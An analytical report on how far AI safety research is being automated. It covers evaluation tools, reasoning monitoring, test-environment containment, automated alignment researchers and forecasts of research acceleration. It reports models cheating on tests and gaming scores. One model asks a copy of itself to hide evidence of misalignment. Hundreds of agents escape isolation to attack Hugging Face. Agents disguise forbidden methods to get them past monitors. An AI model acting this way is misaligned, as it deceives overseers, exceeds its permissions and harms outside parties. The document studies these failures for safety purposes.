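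The main response is to avoid training models against what they write in their reasoning, so that they have less pressure to hide their intentions there. OpenAI follows this restriction, and METR counted that in its favour in June. METR also thought it a good sign that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, since a company that catches cheating would probably also catch something worse. But in some of OpenAI's incidents with the model, it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

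Reading models' reasoning has become a weaker check but has not failed, and it now depends on companies refraining from a certain kind of training. This has created less work for people than one might expect. AI companies were using language models to read other models' reasoning before late 2025, presumably because no team of people could read so much text. Managers decide whether to refrain from the training, which takes few researchers, although more are needed to find out how far the reasoning can be trusted.

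### Keeping test agents inside their test environments

Testers run agents in closed environments so that dangerous actions don't affect the outside world. In 2026, this practice came under strain because agents could act over many steps and in large numbers. An earlier warning came in September 2024, when OpenAI's system card for its o1 model described a security exercise that was accidentally broken. The model got the answer through a part of the test system that the testers had not meant it to reach.

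Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents, taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, had probably carried it out. METR reported in August, after an independent investigation, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying more to find out how the test was scored than to steal the answers. The motive resembles the one behind the cheating METR had seen in GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks before the attack, but the consequences were far worse.

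At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April, and blamed misconfigured evaluations. These incidents fit the moving-target argument less well, because closed environments are an old technique in computer security and the mistakes in setting them up were ordinary. But the agents had become able to do real damage when somebody made a mistake. A company could prevent many such incidents by applying existing methods more carefully, and an AI may be good at checking a configuration.

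People made the immediate decisions. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each published a report on the Hugging Face attack, so one failure created work for three organisations.

The iXBT article reports that the documented working week of OpenAI's safety and alignment staff grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and that OpenAI attributes this partly to the events of July. That increase would turn a 40-hour week into one of 71 hours, so the figure may count recorded activity instead of hours worked. The article also wrongly blames Hugging Face's own agents for the July attack, so its paraphrase of OpenAI may also be unreliable.

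The same article offers some evidence of how much AI contributed. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two of its recent models came from. The safety researchers credited all the ideas to people, though AI had helped implement them. Researchers may overrate their own contribution, and the question was about the models generally, so their answers don't show who thought of the repairs after July.

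### Behavioural auditing and Petri

An alignment audit is an investigation of a model for bad behaviour that nobody has specified beforehand. It became a distinct task for people in March 2025, when Anthropic published an exercise in which four teams investigated a model that the company's researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the teams found the objective.

In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent could win a version of the same exercise in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. The agents were clearly worse than the human teams, but only four months had passed. In October, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates much of the work. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an employee who discovers fraud at work. One AI model then talks to the model under investigation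 over many turns, playing the user and simulating the tools and surroundings. Another reads the transcripts and scores them for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Anthropic's first trial covered 14 leading models and 111 situations. An experiment with automated researchers in August 2026 also used Petri.

This case supports the reply. Researchers spent a lot of time holding thousands of conversations and reading them all, and language models were already good at both. Unlike METR's problem with long tasks, this problem didn't require a new kind of measurement.

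Some of the work stayed with people. According to Transformer, auditing agents have "many limitations". People still have to choose which behaviours to look for. As Bowkis and colleagues note, they also have to judge whether the tests cover enough situations and whether the model has really improved or has only learned to satisfy the measure. Petri itself also needed repairs. Its simulated situations can look artificial, so the model being audited may recognise the test, and Anthropic added a filter for unrealistic situations in early 2026. A repair made by a few people benefits everyone who uses the tool, so the number of audits can grow enormously without much increase in the number of auditors.

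### How the five cases compare

| Tool | First clear warning | Problem or task appeared | Who responded | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon test | March 2025, from its own trend | May 2026 | METR's staff and contractors | Flagged cheating, but failed to design useful new tests |
| Behavioural tests | 2014 | 2024 | Developers and outside testers | Filtered out artificial scenarios |
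| Written reasoning | 2023 | 2025 | Developers, by limiting training | Read the reasoning |
| Closed test environments | 2024 or earlier | 2026 | Companies and outside investigators | Helped to carry out people's ideas, by staff accounts |
| Behavioural audits | No separate warning | March 2025, as a task for people | Anthropic | Took over most of the routine work within seven months |

In four of the cases, someone saw the problem at least a year before it became serious. That is long enough to train a person, and also long enough to build an automated procedure in advance, as Hobbhahn recommends, so the warnings do not clearly favor either side of the argument. Much depends on whether anyone acts on them. METR published the trend that predicted its shortage of long tasks, and it still ran short.

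AI did the high-volume work in nearly every case, while people decided what to look for and what to do about it. This division fits Bowkis and colleagues' account of early automation. The cases are therefore weak evidence that demand for people will keep growing, because the growth has been in the high-volume work and people make only a few decisions.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

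Some safety problems need no new work because better models solve them. In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested this systematically in *Safetywashing*, using many language models. They combined each model's scores on standard ability tests into a single number for general capability, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed that number across the models.

Scores on many safety tests closely tracked general capability. More capable models usually did better on common tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, whether or not anyone had worked on their safety. Other measures, such as resistance to flattering the user, had little connection with capability. More capable models were also more dangerous in one respect, because they had more knowledge that could help somebody make weapons. Scores on one common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy improved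 with capability, while scores on a purer measure of the same property hardly did.

If scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability, a company can improve its score by waiting for its next model. Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned that companies could present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. Their result also matters for the moving-target argument, which relies on capability gains creating safety tasks. Such gains also eliminate some safety tasks, without any work by automated researchers.

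Later evidence suggests that the worst kinds of misconduct don't disappear in this way. In the 2025 comparison of nine product families, four of the newer models misbehaved more than their predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often in METR's test, was among the most capable models of its time. But neither finding comes from applying Ren and colleagues' method to newer systems, which would require scores from many models on the same tests. Transformer reports that existing trustworthiness benchmarks mostly cover privacy, stereotypes and misinformation. The researchers it interviewed knew of no public benchmark that tests whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research by itself.

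### Tasks that nobody records

People have little reason to write a paper about a test that works on three generations of models in a row. Even the Petri case is on record because Anthropic built a product and announced it. AI must also have taken over many smaller tasks on the first day, such as rewriting a test script for a new model, and people may not remember them as tasks.

METR's January update gives a rough idea of how much of its old task collection needed work, though METR didn't publish it for that purpose. Of the 170 tasks, METR removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. The other 102, or 60%, carried over unchanged, so most of the tasks needed no attention that year, even in the best-known case of models outgrowing a safety tool. METR also moved all its tests to Inspect, a free program from the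 UK's AI Security Institute, with only small differences in the results.

But a task can survive unchanged and still lose its value for measuring newer models. Many of the 102 tasks were probably too easy to tell the newest models apart, though they worked as well as ever for measuring older or smaller ones.

The sample is also skewed in the other direction, because some failures go unrecorded. If a model recognises a test and doesn't mention it, the testers record a pass and miss their tool's failure. METR's worry about models that misbehave less concerns this kind of gap. Confidentiality adds to the gap. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on confidential information.

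A fair test of the moving-target argument would start with a complete list of the safety checks a company ran on one model. For the next model, someone would record which checks ran unchanged, which needed repair, which the company replaced, and how many hours of human work each change took. Companies have most of this information in their records. Repeating this over three or four generations of models would show whether the hours were rising, which a collection of memorable failures cannot show.

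## Experiments in which AI systems did safety research

The recorded cases rarely show whether a repair needed a person, because nobody gave the same repair to an AI for comparison. In 2026 several groups came closer to such a comparison by giving research problems to AI agents, and sometimes to people as well, and grading the results. The agents did very well on problems that came with a score and badly on open research questions without one.

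### A weak teacher and a strong student

Researchers have trained a strong AI model on labels from a weaker one to study, on a small scale, how people might supervise AI more capable than themselves. Some of the weak model's labels are wrong, and the task is to find a training method that brings out what the strong model can do despite these errors.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study published on Anthropic's alignment blog in April 2026, gave this task to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. They measured success by the share of a gap that a method recovers:

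gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, the method has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, using 800 combined hours at a cost of about $18,000. The human figure is a weak baseline because the researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked several times as many hours.

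The agents' methods carried over unevenly to other settings. Their best one also worked for checking mathematics and computer code. Another worked for mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code. The researchers adapted one of the better methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspected that they had drawn out the model's existing knowledge badly, but they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

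The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some learned the correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents bypassed the weak teacher by running the programs to see which ones worked. When the researchers patched the test environment, the agents found new tricks. Automation had created the new work of policing the agents, which people did in this study.

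Wen and colleagues chose the problem, built the datasets, removed shortcuts from them and decided what would count as success. They also gave each agent a different starting direction, which led to faster progress because undirected agents soon converged on a few familiar ideas. The newsletter Import AI (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes proposing research directions as "the only meaningful role a human played in this research", which understates the researchers' contribution. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

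### Ten failures that already had tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* extended this approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour in August 2026. The version on Anthropic's blog, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower title is more accurate, because all ten failures were already well characterised.

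Besides sycophancy, jailbreaks and deception, the ten failures include prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing), power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The agents worked on open models with two to seven billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked the usable model with the most room to improve, which made large gains more likely than on a well-behaved model.

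Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a forum. Each attempt took half an hour on one graphics chip. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, so that it couldn't invent a rationale after seeing the result. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

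For each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap to perfection that a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of its gap to 1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed, which one low result reduces more than it would an ordinary average. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark has a geometric mean of zero.

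According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the agents' top method beat the untreated model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods mostly held up in audits with Petri and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The hidden test was less demanding than it sounds. It used new scenarios or a new format, but Chen and colleagues required it to probe the same mechanism as the visible tests. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, for example, so a model that stopped doing the first might still do the second. The check against damage to the model's other abilities was also loose. The methods lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They still passed because the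 test was too small to distinguish drops of less than roughly 11 to 13 points from chance.

In a side experiment, the agents' results depended heavily on the choice of tests. A team of agents that tried to reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. Three other teams, each working on jailbreaks with one benchmark, had the same problem. Some of their methods scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests.

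Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. Petri audits rated misconduct from 1 to 10 for four deception methods from different points in the ranking. The average rating fell from 8.1 for one of the weakest methods to 5.4 for one in the middle, but the top method got 5.7. Four methods are too few to show that safety stops improving in the middle of the ranking, but the search may have been optimising scores that no longer tracked safety beyond that point.

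The ten main experiments used a strong model to fix weak ones, but safety work at the frontier requires weaker models to fix stronger ones. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on a general capability index (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and Petri audits of all ten failures scored its solutions. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

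Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the scheme in which each model helps make its successor safe. It worked over a very small step in capability and on failures that people had already named. The released model's training presumably dealt with many other failures that the audits didn't measure.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method, which Chen's team then implemented and ran three times. On all seven failures, the agents found a better method than the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human participants were paid $150 an hour.

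Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. A researcher who sets the learning rate (how strongly each example changes the model) too high may damage the model's general abilities and score zero, while an agent that makes the same mistake can see the result and lower the rate. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, so the agents had an unusually low score to beat. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

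The agents' best result was the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which would have scored well by luck. If every method really closed 50% of the gap and chance moved a typical score by four points, the best of 150 attempts would appear to close about 60%. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would appear to close about 54%, so the agents would seem to win without having a better idea. On some failures, chance cannot explain all of the agents' lead, but nobody knows how much of it is luck.

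Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. This comparison makes the agents' lead look larger than it was, because the summary also reports that their best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The best agent and human methods for deception shared a core idea, which was to train the model to give the honest answer it would give without pressure. The agents may have done better mostly by refining that idea.

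The difference in cost is also smaller than it appears from the hourly rates. The $4 rate covers the use of Claude but not the computers that trained the models. Wen and colleagues put the cost of both at about $22 an hour. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost up to $5,280 per failure, while the human ideas cost up to about $5,100 per failure in researchers' time. For that money, the agents would test about 150 methods and the researchers would produce only about four untested ones, so the agents would still be better value for this kind of search.

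Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents needed people to suggest a direction. They started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. This seems to answer Clark's question about when machines could choose their own directions, at least for known failures. But the agents without a human idea had already read the human literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, and on power seeking, 95% used one established family of methods. When the team removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though this was a single trial. Agents working on a failure that nobody has studied would have no literature on it to survey.

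Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for fixes on a scale that people can't match, and people refine the most promising fixes. This leaves people with less work per failure than before, most of it at the start.

Somebody also has to check that the agents' results are genuine. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, and the researchers excluded them. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In other cases it had imitated the benchmark in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three of its ranking. The monitor was again Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may share some of their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because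 Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a different kind of problem, one that was not about fixing a known failure. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper graded the result as if they were reviewing it for the conference. One paper, partly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other is about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it can handle.

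Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, time on graphics chips and full internet access. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and did all the other engineering themselves. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of 11 colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

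The reviewers, who had written the original papers, rejected both results, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Neither had much doubt. The agents' first ideas resembled the original researchers' own, but the agents dropped them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables tried a few signals that failed and then argued that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

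More money or time would probably not have helped, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's software for running agents. The new agent spent the $3,000 in just over two days and found a realistic dataset that the first agent had missed, but it still produced a paper with no new contribution.

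The study is weak evidence about AI research in general. It covers two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and had already answered the same question in their own way. Several of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The study also had no human control group. The original authors worked for months, and few researchers starting from scratch could write a paper for a leading conference in six days. The evidence about where the agents went wrong is stronger, because the same failures appeared with two models and two sets of software.

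Within a few months, Opus 4.8 therefore beat 28 researchers on one kind of problem and clearly failed on another. The lack of a score on the second may explain the difference, but beating an untested proposal is also much easier than getting a paper into NeurIPS, and 150 half-hour attempts allow far more trial and error than one long project.

In experiments that scored the agents, some cheated to raise their scores. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of that kind, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the agents' own experiments contradicted them. One explanation is that these agents had no score to manipulate.

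AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing score. If they could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train agents on their verdicts, and open-ended research would become more like the problems agents already handle well. But both papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the AI reviewers could tell good papers from bad or would have rejected any paper.

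### How long two known failures waited

These studies allow a rough estimate of the automation delay for sycophancy and jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study for each problem: Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt on jailbreaks, published in July, and Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, published in October. An early automated fix for both came in 2026, when *A3*, by Zhang, Sleight and Benton, described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with minimal human intervention.

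| | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Widely cited study | October 2023 | July 2023 |
| Automated fix in *A3* | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Delay | 29 months | 32 months |
| Delay if counted to the August 2026 study | 34 months | 37 months |

A researcher who started on either problem when the study appeared and needed six months to become useful would have had about two years of work before an agent could do part of it.

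The figure probably overstates the delay for a new failure today. For most of those months, no agent could run a training experiment from start to finish, so agents could not work on either problem until AI in general improved. That is why both delays end in the same month, and why the delay would be shorter for a failure that researchers described later. For example, one of the main deception benchmarks dates from March 2025, only 17 months before agents improved a model's score on it. The estimate also depends on when somebody chose to run the experiment, and an agent might have succeeded earlier if anyone had tried.

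The figure is too low in other respects. People still picked the tests and set the rules in the August study, so agents had not taken over the whole task. The study mainly targeted small models, and a fix that works on those may fail on a widely used product. The starting date of 2023 is also too late, since Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that training on human feedback can make models more sycophantic. We can calculate a delay only for failures that agents have begun to fix. The others have longer delays, so leaving them out lowers the average.

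For jailbreaks, the wait for an automated fix had two parts. HarmBench, one of the benchmarks the agents used, appeared in February 2024, seven months after the study by Wei and colleagues. During those months researchers were still working out how to measure the problem. The automated fix came 25 months later. Better agents can shorten the second part to days, as the 48-hour runs show, but they can shorten the first only if they can also work out what to measure.

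### Defining a problem and fixing it

Before an agent could start on any of the ten failures, somebody had to notice the behaviour, decide what counted as an instance, and build a test that measured it. Chen and colleagues then checked each candidate benchmark by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses to see whether the labels were right and whether the model was misbehaving or had only misunderstood the question. They also rejected tests that duplicated others. The agents then received a definition of the bad behaviour, a list of benchmarks and a starting score.

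Other evidence suggests that agents are weaker at this earlier stage. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examines how people direct research agents in creating benchmarks, and finds that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. This finding favors the paper's argument for research by people and AI together, but it agrees with METR's experience that models' designs for new evaluations were not useful. The paper also reports that current agents can't adequately locate where another agent has cheated, which would make them poor at maintaining a benchmark that agents are trying to exploit.

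Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot address a failure that has no benchmark. A failure may lack one because it has only just appeared in the most capable models, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring it. The moving-target argument relies on these problems. Later work also starts from known failures. *ReSI* (2026), which uses automated experiments to improve a model's safety in repeated rounds, tailors its methods to the vulnerabilities already identified in the model and accepts each change only if it passes a fixed test.

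Finding fixes may also become slower. An agent was able to try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour. Some serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and measuring a rare one could take many such runs. If one trial takes three days instead of half an hour, 150 trials on the same machine would take more than a year. Chen and colleagues expect this to make alignment progress more slowly than capabilities. Running trials in parallel would help but would cost more.

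They also propose tools that would automate part of the definition. One would take a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure and generate a realistic test for it, which should be hard for the model to recognise as a test. If this worked, a gap like the seven months between the jailbreak study and HarmBench might shrink to days, and people would only have to notice the failure. Another tool would try to automate that step too, by predicting a model's new failures from its training, its abilities and the failures of its predecessors.

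So far, these are plans. In the experiments that worked, timing began after people had defined the problem, so the 6.4 hours measure how quickly agents can improve on a known task. They don't measure how long it would take to write the first test for a new failure, or who would write it. Researchers could use the records of past models to help answer that. They could give an agent only what people knew when one generation of models came out, ask it to name and test for the failures of the next, and compare its list with what people later found.

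## Measurements and forecasts of how fast research is being automated

In the experiments with automated researchers, people chose the problems the agents worked on. AI companies also record how much of their everyday research AI does, and economists and forecasters have begun to use these records. The records cover far more work than any experiment, but the published figures don't separate safety work from other work.

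### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (R&D), up from under 1% in February. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this as work that AI completes on its own with only high-level human supervision, and gives the starting point as 1% in March. To calculate the share, Anthropic sorted its R&D into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each one. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), Anthropic has not published the list or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

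The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. No outside check supports the announcement. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged its own success.

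By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday its research staff put in. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent left running overnight raises the ratio even if it achieves nothing.

OpenAI's success rates come closer to measuring automation, but an AI classifier decides whether each task succeeded, and the company leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. This excludes many of the tasks that are hard to supervise, which are the ones most likely to stay with people.

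OpenAI also sorts its agents' output by type of research activity, and high-level planning makes up a tiny part of it. The company says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. However, it measures output in tokens, which are fragments of words. Agents could therefore influence many decisions without producing much planning text, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

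Some of the best evidence about what happens to people's work is anecdotal. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got better at fixing such problems, and one team stopped its sessions and worked on improving other systems instead.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code for people to check. AI can already do part of that review. The Decoder reports a retrospective analysis in which an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's chatbot website. That leaves people a role in catching the other two thirds for now, but the figure doesn't show how long that role will last.

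Automating a large amount of research work doesn't necessarily speed up research by as much. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

### How the list of tasks affects the result

None of these figures separates newly created tasks from old ones, so none measures the automation delay. Suppose, for example, that a safety team divides its time equally among ten kinds of task, and AI leads none of them. A year later AI leads six, and the team spends half its time on the other four and half on new tasks. AI now leads 60% of the work if tasks are weighted by the team's original hours, but almost none if they are weighted by its current hours, because people spend hardly any time on the tasks that AI has taken over.

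Both results are correct, and they should diverge in this way if the moving-target argument is right. A company could test this prediction by publishing both, along with the total hours people worked. If the reply is right and AI also takes the new tasks, total hours will fall unless people find more to do on the old tasks.

Anthropic could also record when each kind of task first appeared and when Claude began to lead it, which would measure the delay between the two. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports on R&D automation, because companies' current disclosures are incomplete and uneven. They also say data are lacking on which tasks are likely to stay difficult to automate.

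### When progress would keep speeding up

AI that helps with research helps build better AI, which can then help more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would keep AI progress accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

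Suppose researchers want to raise the score by one point through better algorithms alone. Judging by how scores have risen with computing power, they would have to make training about 15% more efficient. Having used up some easy improvements, they would find the next point harder to gain. Past growth rates suggest that research effort must also rise by about 15% to keep the pace of progress the same. If the one-point gain in capability adds more than that to research effort, progress speeds up by itself. If it adds less, progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. As a formula, the condition is:

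1 × e × 6.5 > 1, so e must be more than about 0.15

Here 1 is past growth in efficiency divided by past growth in research inputs, e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point, and 6.5 is the number of index points that come with each 2.7-fold rise in computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate e. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

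Both numbers are uncertain. The threshold rests on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold. Using the tenfold estimate, with the other inputs unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the economists expect the return to be rising. If it had climbed steadily from zero, it would now be about 17%, already above the threshold. A fourfold gain would therefore be compatible with self-sustaining acceleration today, but a twofold gain probably would not. The calculation is more convincing as a guide to what to measure than as evidence of how close AI companies are to the threshold.

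### What this means for the arrival of new tasks

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates the speed of progress from its tendency to amplify itself, using a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. When the number is above one, a small gain in research ability leads to larger gains in later development cycles, and when it is below one, the effect of the gain fades. A company below one can still progress quickly by spending heavily on chips and staff, and a company that has just passed one may not look any faster at first. New safety tasks can therefore arrive quickly whether the number is above or below one.

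Improvements at one company can also speed up progress at another. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads, in the next cycle, to a gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and one 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but the two together could, because each gain leads to further gains totaling 1.1 times its size. Measurements from a single company can therefore miss the point at which the industry's total return passes 1 and acceleration becomes self-sustaining.

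If progress accelerates, shorter model generations leave people less time on each task. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, which could limit how short generations get. If each generation took at least three months, and AI needed four generations to take over a task that people could learn in six months, people would still have at least six months of useful work on it. Developers might avoid the limit by repeatedly improving one model after its main training. If they couldn't, each new model might be a bigger step than the last and bring more new tasks at once.

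AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve sooner at work that is easy to verify, such as making training more efficient, than at messier work. Companies would then produce stronger models faster without having AI that could reliably judge whether those models were safe. Safety researchers would have more hard-to-supervise tasks and no quicker way to hand them over to AI. The moving-target argument would be right that people are still needed, but they would have less time to do the work well.

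### Tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. AI progress helps in two ways. Better capability lets AI do more of the tasks, and better efficiency lets it produce more on those tasks from the same chips. The tasks depend on one another, so even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output beyond a ceiling:

ceiling = (1 / (1 − a))^(1 / (1 − s))

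Here a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and s measures how well progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others. If s is zero, research needs every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's main estimate of s is 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if s = 0 | Ceiling if s = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |

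The first row uses Anthropic's figure for the work that Claude leads, which is only a rough stand-in for the tasks that AI can do alone. With either value of s, research at that stage could be at most about twice as fast as without AI. People's work would still limit the speed of research until AI could do much more.

In the long run, however, the output of AI researchers per chip will probably limit progress more than the tasks left to people. Tadepalli uses past trends to estimate how fast progress in capability and efficiency feeds back into research. Capability, which determines the tasks left to people, gets 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22), and efficiency, the output per chip, gets 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerates by itself only if both exceed one, which happened in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of such an acceleration.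 Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

Tadepalli reaches this result by assuming that AI can do every task shorter than a certain length and no longer ones, and then estimating that length from METR's time horizons. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. If people started with half of all the work, they would have roughly 1% left after four doublings, which would take about a year and a half at the model's pace.

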